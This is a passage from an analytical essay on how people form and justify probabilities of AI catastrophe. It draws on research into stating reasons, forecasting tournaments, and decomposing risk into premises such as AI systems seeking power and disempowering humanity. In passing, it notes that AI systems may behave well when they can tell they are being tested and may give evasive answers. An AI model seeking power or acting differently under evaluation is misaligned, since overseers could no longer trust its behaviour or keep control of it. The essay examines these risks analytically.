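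Her justification is also easy to lose. Once she learns that experts' feelings of confidence are a poor guide where they have had no feedback, she has a reason to doubt her 30%, and Goldman's no-defeater clause requires her to take it into account. She would then be in the same position as Jones, whose process works but who has good reason to think it doesn't. Strangely, a researcher who had never heard of the finding might keep her justification, because Goldman expects people to think through the evidence they already have but not to gather more. Few people who publish a p(doom) could claim not to know about this evidence.

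## Whether having to state reasons makes judgment more or less accurate

Psychologists have tested the effect of having to state reasons on tasks that range from rating jam to forecasting wars, and on some of them it made people do worse. So the usual assumption that a forecaster who can't explain her p(doom) would improve her estimate by working out an explanation, or at worst leave it unchanged, doesn't always hold.

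### Jams, courses and faces

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students considered college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The first two groups made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did.

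The two exercises seem to do harm in different ways. Looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. For example, a student might rate a jam lower for being lumpy because lumps are easy to mention, even if they had little effect on how much she liked it. Evaluating many attributes pulls ratings toward the middle, so people distinguish less between good and bad options.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons could give someone a better-informed attitude than they had before. They expect it to do harm because they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. So these experiments count against asking for reasons only where the unexplained judgment was already good.

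Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had already found a related effect in 1990, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Half wrote a description of the robber while the others did an unrelated writing task, and then everyone tried to pick him out of a photo lineup. Those who had described him succeeded 25 percentage points less often.

Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original video. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and twenty minutes on a crossword. The first protocol mistakenly put the crossword after the description instead of before it, so 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again with the crossword first.

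| When participants described the robber | Drop in correct identifications, 1990 | Drop in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, with a wait before the lineup | 22 points | 4 points |
| After a wait, just before the lineup | 25 points | 16 points |

In the first version, the effect was too small for any one laboratory to establish alone. In the second, all 22 laboratories found a drop.

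Describing the robber may have made people more cautious without damaging their memory of him. Among those who got the lineup wrong, people who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick an innocent man. The robber was in every lineup, so caution could only lower their scores.

Words can also improve perception. Biederman and Shiffrar's page of instructions helped novices sex chicks by naming the feature that mattered. Few people, however, have words that would distinguish one man's face from seven similar ones. The harm from describing what one sees may therefore depend on whether the available words capture what the person is responding to.

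### The claim that unconscious thought decides better

In 2004 and 2006, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people given long lists of facts about several cars or apartments chose better after working on an unrelated task than after thinking the choice over. They argued that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought. If they were right, a forecaster with dozens of considerations about AI to weigh might do better to work on something unrelated than to write out her argument.

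In six early experiments by proponents of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. Other researchers often failed to find the effect. In 2011, its defenders statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and argued that the effect was real but appeared only under certain conditions.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, set up those conditions for 399 psychology students. Each student chose once among four cars and once among four apartments, with twelve facts about each option. The students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after a word-search puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also pooled 61 results from this kind of experiment. Only 12 showed a statistically significant advantage for distraction,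 and those came from small studies. The average advantage was 0.15 standard deviations, falling to 0.02 after correction for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

So there is no good evidence that people should leave hard choices to unconscious thought. But deliberation didn't help either, since the students did about as well after a puzzle as after deliberating. Those who could deliberate for as long as they liked stopped after 23 seconds on average, which is very different from writing out an argument for other people to criticize.

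### Answering to an audience

Psychologists use the term "accountability" for having to justify oneself to others. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished accountability for how someone reached a judgment (process accountability) from accountability for whether the judgment was right (outcome accountability). A critic who demands the reasons behind a p(doom) is asking for process accountability.

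In most laboratory studies, having to state reasons improves judgment. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who expected to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who expected to answer for results. They also searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep putting resources into failing projects.

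The advantage depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three experiments in which people had to combine several cues into one judgment. According to Patil and colleagues' summary, process accountability helped with simple tasks that people could work through analytically, but not with tasks that required them to consider the cues as a whole. Judging an AI system by its good behavior is a task of the second kind, because good behavior means less if the system can tell that people are testing it.

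The effect of having to state reasons also depends on whether people know what their audience wants to hear. Participants in most of the laboratory studies didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of. Patil and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty makes people look for a position they could defend to anyone, which leads them to consider several sides. Inside an organization with settled ideas about good reasoning, people can say what they know others will accept. A researcher on accountability told Government Executive (2017) about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone.

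According to the same researcher, people who have to answer for a statement they can't take back put most of their effort into working out why they are right and their critics are wrong, and they become more extreme and rigid. People who expect questions but have not yet committed themselves are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own view.

Accountability can also change how people weigh evidence. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) cite some studies in which accountability made people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously, and others in which it made them more easily distracted by cues that reveal little. A forecaster who has to justify her figure might give weight to a statistic mainly because she can cite it. The likely effect of requiring reasons therefore depends on the circumstances. In a 2003 chapter, Lerner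 and Tetlock try to predict when accountability will reduce bias, have no effect or make matters worse.

### Scoring forecasters on their reasoning

Most laboratory experiments on accountability last a single session. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people for ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters could answer 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could write a justification for each answer.

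The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to three scoring systems. The first group was scored only on accuracy. The second was scored only on process, with half the score based on other forecasters' ratings of their written justifications and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often. The third group's scores weighted accuracy and process equally.

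The error score in the table comes from averaging each group's forecasts. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a score of 0.5. The last column shows how often a reader changed a forecast after seeing one of the group's justifications.

| What the forecasters were scored on | Error of the group's average forecast | Justifications that changed a reader's forecast |
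|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The forecasters held accountable for their reasoning wrote the most persuasive justifications but made the least accurate forecasts. Individual forecasters differed much less than the group averages did. The group scored on accuracy increased its lead during the season, though, probably because its members received accuracy scores about three times a month and adjusted their approach.

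Readers who changed a forecast after seeing a justification still became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. Of a thousand readers shown a justification from the process group, about 106 would change their forecasts and about 90 of those would improve, compared with about 82 and 70 for the accuracy group. Scoring writers on their reasoning led more readers to change their forecasts, but the changes were no more helpful on average.

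All three groups could give reasons, so the experiment doesn't compare forecasting with and without them. Chang and colleagues also had a group that was not held accountable, and its error was much higher, at 0.41. But its members joined by a different route and got no feedback, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from the lack of accountability.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyze nearly 100,000 short rationales from two forecasting tournaments. One habit they looked for in particular was comparing the case with similar past cases. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium range or longer in the summer of 2019, one forecaster made such a comparison by noting that the last such launch had been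 in 2017. Another made no comparison and wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored.

The other habit was weighing conflicting considerations. Karvetski and colleagues distinguish this from piling up reasons for the same conclusion. They describe the first as writing more "howevers" and the second as writing more "moreovers".

In the 2019 tournament of 485 forecasters, accuracy correlated at 0.18 with comparing cases and 0.20 with weighing conflicting considerations. Its correlation with accumulating supporting reasons was 0.11, about the same as with the length of the rationale. In the larger 2010–2015 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.32 with comparing cases and 0.28 with weighing conflicting considerations. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

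These results suggest that a high p(doom) deserves little extra trust for being supported by ten separate stories of how AI could kill everyone, and the same goes for a low one supported by ten reassurances. A forecaster who also explains what counts against her conclusion shares a habit with accurate forecasters.

But the correlations don't show that writing good reasons makes forecasters more accurate. The same ability may make a forecaster both accurate and good at writing rationales. Karvetski and colleagues also left out rationales of fewer than ten words, so they couldn't compare people who gave reasons with people who gave none.

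The teams in the larger tournament provide better evidence of a benefit, because the organizers assigned ordinary forecasters to them at random. In the first year, the organizers asked team members to justify their forecasts to each other. Working in a team raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, while process accountability added only 0.04. Team members also shared news and links, so giving reasons can't account for all of the gain. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) has the same limitation. Among its 743 forecasters, those in teams did better, but the teams both pooled information and discussed their reasons.

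### Stated reasons and real causes

The reasons a forecaster writes down may not be what produced her probability. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, they thought people could observe mental contents, such as a feeling of alarm, but not the processes that produce them. Critics replied that the idea of a "process" was unclear and that introspective access is hard to test. In 2002 Wilson admitted that the original claims went too far.

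The forecasting tournaments offer some support for a weaker version of the claim, which is easier to defend. In the last year of the larger tournament, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Karvetski and colleagues found that these ticks correlated only 0.29 with their software's assessment of the written rationales. The software's assessment also predicted accuracy better than the ticks did (a correlation of 0.33 against 0.15). The software makes mistakes too, and its assessments agreed only moderately with those of human readers, but forecasters' reports of how they had reasoned were still a poor guide even to what they had written.

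A tidy rationale can therefore hide the real grounds for a judgment. Suppose an alignment researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% and says her figure rests mainly on an argument that triples the odds. If a critic refutes the argument, her odds should fall from 3:7 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%. If she stays at 30%, it may be because her figure never depended much on the argument and might instead come from an incident she saw at work and finds hard to describe. The critic, however, may conclude that she is stubborn.

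Before examining an argument that someone gives for her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, a critic can ask how far the estimate would fall if the argument failed. If she says "hardly at all", there is little point in spending long on it, and the critic can ask what else the estimate rests on. The argument may still interest other people, since its soundness doesn't depend on whether it convinced her.

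### Which of these tasks is AI forecasting like?

The experiments on jam and faces do little to justify refusing to explain a whole p(doom). Participants had tasted the jam or seen the robber, so they started with a fairly good judgment that putting it into words could make worse. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, nobody has a skilled intuition about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Estimating that chance also involves questions about companies and governments, which are much closer to the tournament questions than to recognizing a face.

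Some judgments behind the estimate are more like recognizing a face. An engineer may sense that a system's answers have become evasive before she can say what has changed. If a colleague makes her describe the evasiveness and then immediately asks whether a second system shows it too, she is in the same position as the witnesses who did worst. It would be safer to let her rate both systems first and explain afterwards. Her ratings would still need checking, but they would not have been influenced by her attempt to describe the evasiveness.

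The tournament's most accurate method isn't available for the catastrophe itself, because nobody can score a p(doom) against results. Tetlock and Mellers list further obstacles that would apply even to smaller AI disasters. If a warning leads a government to act, the disaster may not happen, and the forecaster will look wrong even though the warning helped. They cite the Y2K computer bug as a disputed case. Deadlines can also be arbitrary. Someone who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the date but much closer to the truth than most experts.

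The tournament didn't use comparable groups to test whether asking for reasons is better than asking for nothing. The laboratory evidence favors asking, but mostly for people who didn't know their audience's views and hadn't yet committed to their own. Few people who publish a p(doom) are in that position. A researcher who posts on an AI safety forum knows that many readers are worried, and an executive who speaks to investors knows that they would like reassurance. Anyone whose number has been public for years also has a reputation tied to it. Asking such a person for reasons may only lead them to defend the same number better.

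Tournament rationales are also much shorter than the usual case for or against AI doom. They averaged 73 words in the 2019 tournament, whereas people have written whole books about AI extinction. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tournaments with thirty or more questions make it hard to spend ten hours on any one of them. A longer argument gives its author more room to consider objections, but also to talk herself into something. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has warned that putting a view into words can become rationalization.

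To reduce these risks, a forecaster can privately note a probability, then write out her reasons, including those against her view, before she knows who will read them. Then she can estimate the probability again. Suppose her estimate falls from 30% to 15%. Writing may have reminded her of evidence she had neglected, or it may have drawn her attention away from something she couldn't express. If she can point to the neglected evidence, she has a good reason to prefer 15%. If she can't, she could wait a week and make a new estimate without rereading what she wrote. A return to 30% would suggest that her written reasons left out part of what her estimate rests on, though it wouldn't show that 30% is right.

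## Overall gut estimates compared with estimates built from separate premises

A forecaster who has written out her reasons can also use decomposition, giving each reason a probability and calculating her p(doom) from those numbers. Hinton's 10 to 20% is a holistic estimate, an overall judgment that he didn't calculate from parts. Decomposition lets other people see where they disagree with her, but it can also change her estimate, and alignment researchers have argued for years about whether the change is an improvement.

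### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. In 2023 the company Good Judgment published forecasts of the same premises by superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Each percentage is the probability that a premise is true if all the premises above it are true.

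| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
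| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall probability of an AI existential catastrophe from about 5% to over 10%. By existential catastrophe he means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, even if it doesn't kill everyone. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which changes to the premises he had in mind. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would bring the product to 12%, but so would a large increase in one or two of them.

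The six probabilities Carlsmith multiplied were themselves gut estimates, though other people could now dispute each one separately. His 65% for the first premise came mainly from his own subjective forecast of AI progress, and he said he hadn't thought very much about the 95% for the last. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

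The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had expected recent AI progress to be slower than it was. This is a reason to doubt their estimate for the first premise, but it gives little reason to doubt their estimates for the last three, which account for their low total.

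The superforecasters' median estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Some of the gap may arise because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's own product. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises, and one gives them 10% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. If any of the gap remains after allowing for this, either the estimates for the separate premises were too low or the overall estimate was too high.

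### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that probabilities estimated step by step tend to be too low, and calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. When Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

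The multiplication itself is valid, since the probability that A, B and C all happen is always P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put in, partly because people avoid high ones. Someone who tries to sound moderate about every premise can end up very confident that the catastrophe won't happen. Six premises at 0.8 each give a probability of 26%, six at 0.65 give 7.5%, and six at 0.5 give 1.6%.

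People also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 35% chance. Each premise, considered alone, is then 65% likely. The chance that all six are true is about 37%, much higher than the 7.5% you get by multiplying the six separate probabilities, because the premises tend to be true together. Anyone who saw the first five come true would be almost sure that AI was hard to control, and should give the sixth about 95%.

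Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that a catastrophe may not need every listed step. Carlsmith accepted this and called his figure a lower bound, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well and knew of no other route to success that was nearly as likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A reader who defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance of a person being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics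 having become a big and successful industry, that also made revival more likely. Working out such effects for about thirty separate probabilities is very hard.

One failed election forecast is weak evidence against multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. In the same discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. But they were mostly forecasting close, familiar events, where it is easier to picture how the earlier stages might come true.

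### Finding where people disagree

Nate Soares commented on Carlsmith's report in 2021, using a shorter version of the argument from its appendix. This version has three premises: that people can build the systems, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that the unsafe ones go on to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

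Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first premise contributes a factor of only 1.3 to that gap, the second 2.7 and the third nearly 5. So they disagreed most about what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system. Carlsmith thought that AI might do great damage without ending human control, and that people would then react. Soares expected few such warnings, and thought people would waste any they got. He predicted that even after the coronavirus pandemic, governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI system killing 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Two people comparing only their totals, 5% and 77%, would have taken longer to find this disagreement.

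Soares suspected that the format had produced much of Carlsmith's 5%. Someone who gives every premise 50% gets about 1.6% from six premises and 12.5% from three, and 5% lies between them. Carlsmith's two versions agree, but he tried to make them consistent, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. Soares also put his own quick figures into the six-premise version and got 69%, eight points below his three-premise total. He took this as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

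His remedy was to write out the case for survival as a list of requirements too. If humanity's survival requires three things to go right, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether survival needs all three. Even a research community that isn't very competent might solve the alignment problem if it turned out to be easy.

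Pessimists can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist argues that if two dozen things change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, people won't solve every resulting problem on the first critical try. The other character asks whether this is the same reasoning the pessimist has mocked elsewhere. If people had an independent 90% chance of handling each of 24 changes, they would have only an 8% chance of handling them all. But a method that worked for one change might well work for most of the others, which would make their overall chance much higher.

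Forecasters who refuse to decompose their estimates still face these choices. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Someone who directly estimates a 40% chance of catastrophe, and gives a 65% chance that the systems will exist by 2070, is committed to at least a 61% chance of catastrophe if they do. She may accept that figure, but if it surprises her, she has found a conflict between two of her own judgments and can't work out from the arithmetic alone which one to change.

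Someone building an estimate from separate premises also has to decide where to divide the argument. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said that some claims do need several unrelated things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery, and that it takes a kind of taste to tell how many separate steps an argument has. If so, a skill that nobody has fully put into words affects the estimate before anyone assigns probabilities to the steps.

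People can also criticize an argument premise by premise without using numbers. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds superhuman AI, so their case depends on the later steps. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to their step from AI systems with imperfect goals to systems that would take over. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that their case requires a sudden leap in AI abilities and that they do little to defend this assumption. These reviews show readers which steps to examine, but not how much the objections should lower the probability of catastrophe. Soares's figures from 2021 imply a 90% chance of catastrophe once the systems can be built. A critic who persuaded him to halve the probability of one of the remaining premises would lower that to 45%, which is still very high.

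### How the form of a question changes the answer

Splitting an event into steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimated probability, while splitting it into different ways it could happen tends to raise it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The probability a person gives to A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s, the support for a description, is how strong the evidence for it seems. A more detailed description usually gets more support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

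In one experiment, Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73% for the same event. Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing examples of an event can also lower its estimated probability if the examples are unusual, so listing strange ways for AI to kill people might make a catastrophe seem less likely.

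A forecaster could therefore get very different figures without learning anything new. She might put AI catastrophe at 8% overall, then give 4% to each of five non-overlapping ways it could happen, for a total of 20%. If she instead lists six things that must all go wrong, she might get 3%. If she compares all three figures, she will at least notice that they conflict.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, a 750,000-fold difference. Many respondents probably had no probability in mind and chose a number that seemed natural in the format they were given.

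People who have studied AI risk for years may be less easily swayed, but they too choose from a limited set of numbers. All six of Carlsmith's probabilities end in 0 or 5, and none is below 40%. Six premises at 40% each multiply to about 0.4%, so a forecaster who never goes below 40% can't reach one in a million, whatever the evidence.

### Formulas that beat the people they imitate

Psychologists can also get numbers from someone who can't explain her judgments by building a formula that imitates them. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had classified 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test scores. For each clinician, he found the weighted sum of test scores that best matched the clinician's judgments. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' results at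 0.31.

That is a small gain, but in 1979 Robyn Dawes reported a larger one from a study in which people predicted graduate students' grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for formulas that imitated the judges. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60. The gain from imitation probably comes from consistency, since tiredness and mood don't affect a formula.

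People could build a formula that imitates a judge's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because it can be fitted to the judgments alone, without data on past outcomes. For example, Carlsmith could give a probability of catastrophe for each of a hundred invented situations with different rates of AI progress, levels of international cooperation and results on safety tests. A formula fitted to his answers would give the same probability for a given situation whatever his mood.

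Such a formula would still copy any consistent bias, so if his estimates were always five times too high, the formula's would be too. Goldberg and Dawes knew that their formulas were improvements because they could compare them with real diagnoses and grades, but nobody could make that comparison for AI catastrophe. A formula would also leave out anything he noticed about the real situation that wasn't among its inputs, and defenders of tacit grounds think such observations matter most.

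### When the gut lags behind

A person's feeling about AI risk can also differ from the view she has worked out. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith writes that he first heard about the danger in 2013 and soon found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but the danger didn't feel real to him. He used to think this was a good reason to be more skeptical, because gut feelings can be more reliable than explicit reasoning. He now gives his gut feelings less weight on this subject.

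One of his reasons is that gut feelings are a poor guide to things very different from the present. Young men going off to war may say, if asked, that they expect to see friends die, and still be shocked when it happens. Most people know they will die but take it in only when a doctor shows them a scan. In these cases, feeling that everything will carry on as normal is hardly evidence that it will, because people have the same feeling when it won't.

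He also noticed his gut feelings changing in response to things he already knew. A friend had told him that people would soon put intelligent agents into simulated worlds, and he had agreed. When researchers then published a paper about 25 AI agents in a simulated village, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. He had already been almost certain that someone would do this, so seeing it should hardly have changed his mind.

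Carlsmith worries that many people will become more alarmed at each new AI system even though they expected systems to improve. A person's probability of catastrophe should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by likelihood. If she is at 1%, she should therefore give less than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2% or more. A 50% chance of reaching 2% would alone bring the average to 1%, and the remaining cases would raise it further because her probability won't fall to exactly zero in all of them.

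Some increases are predictable, however. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and catastrophe a 5% chance if it does, for a total of 4%. She should expect that her estimate will probably rise to 5%, because superhuman AI will probably arrive before she learns whether it is safe. But if her estimate rises to 20% when it arrives, either she has learned something else or one of her original numbers didn't reflect what she believed.

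People whose gut feelings make them skeptical might object that Carlsmith's advice conveniently favors the worried side. He does warn readers to be especially wary of anyone who tells them to distrust their gut. His reasoning also applies to alarm, since a frightening demonstration of an ability that everyone expected is no reason to raise a p(doom). Explicit forecasts, too, can lag behind events. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January how long a software task AI could complete about half the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The past trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though with a wide margin of error, and she thought her forecasts for software were much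 too conservative.

### How much of a detailed forecast is judgment?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, publishes some of the most detailed calculations in the field. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) used several methods to predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They predicted that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

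| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Keeping only those runs of the group's full model that match the current speedup | February 2027 |

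These methods nearly agree, but their inputs include a good deal of judgment, so they may be less independent than they look. The biggest influence on the new forecast was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall rate were only 1.3 times the historical one, in which case AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2.

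Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The group responded by looking for what was wrong with the model. An advantage of explicit forecasts is that errors like this are easier to see than errors in a vague sense of fast progress.

Judgment had a measurable effect on the forecast from a simpler model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. The model predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and would need to make them 20 times as fast. The model assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially, so it has to go from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that each doubling took about 3.5 months,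 but Kokotajlo used 5, partly because two researchers he respected had a "subjective sense" that it was slower. With his figure the model predicts May 2028, about six months later than the date of around November 2027 it would give with 3.5 months.

Impressions of particular AI systems also affect the inputs. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut one input from three years to one because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Because the change is explicit, anyone who thinks he overreacted can restore the three years and see how the forecast date changes.

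These forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, which is roughly Carlsmith's first premise. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings don't even support the next step in the group's own forecast, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. That step may depend on collecting data outside AI research, which METR didn't study.

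If Carlsmith had been certain of his first premise in 2021, he couldn't reasonably have left his other estimates unchanged. With those unchanged, his total would have risen only from 5% to 8%. But his figures for the later premises allowed for the possibility that researchers would have decades to learn how to control such AI systems. If the systems arrive in 2027, he would have to judge each of those premises again.

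## How the meaning of "inside view" changed

Alignment researchers often call a person's own judgment about AI an "inside view" and contrast it with an "outside view". Psychologists coined the terms while studying why people finish projects late, and they blamed the inside view. By 2022, newcomers to AI safety were hearing that they should form an inside view. The phrase had changed meaning by then, so evidence about what the psychologists called the inside view may not apply to a person's own judgment about AI.

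### Late textbooks and late homework

In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the remaining work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years, and that he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

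Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The team had taken an inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and the details of the case. An outside view, which forecasters now also call reference class forecasting, ignores those details and uses the statistics of similar past cases. Kahneman adds in *McKinsey Quarterly* that the expert had taken the inside view too. He knew how other teams had done and could say so as soon as someone asked, but he hadn't used that knowledge in his own estimate.

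Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for this kind of optimism, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it among Canadian students. Students finishing a thesis predicted on average that they would need another 33.9 days, but took 55.5. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. In another study, students had coursework due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0.

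When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and only 3% about what might go wrong. The researchers then tried to correct this optimism in 123 students, who were given a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Some first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. Others did this and also had to describe how the new assignment could follow the same pattern.

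| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past experience made little difference by itself. Linking it to the new assignment removed the students' optimism, but even for homework, the typical error was as large as before, because they now guessed too late roughly as often as too early.

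The planning fallacy is about people's hopes for their own projects. In AI, it applies most directly to a company that expects to finish its safety work before a launch date, and in that case it is a reason to worry more. The student data don't show whether people who imagine a catastrophe in detail overestimate its probability.

### Is there an outside view of AI?

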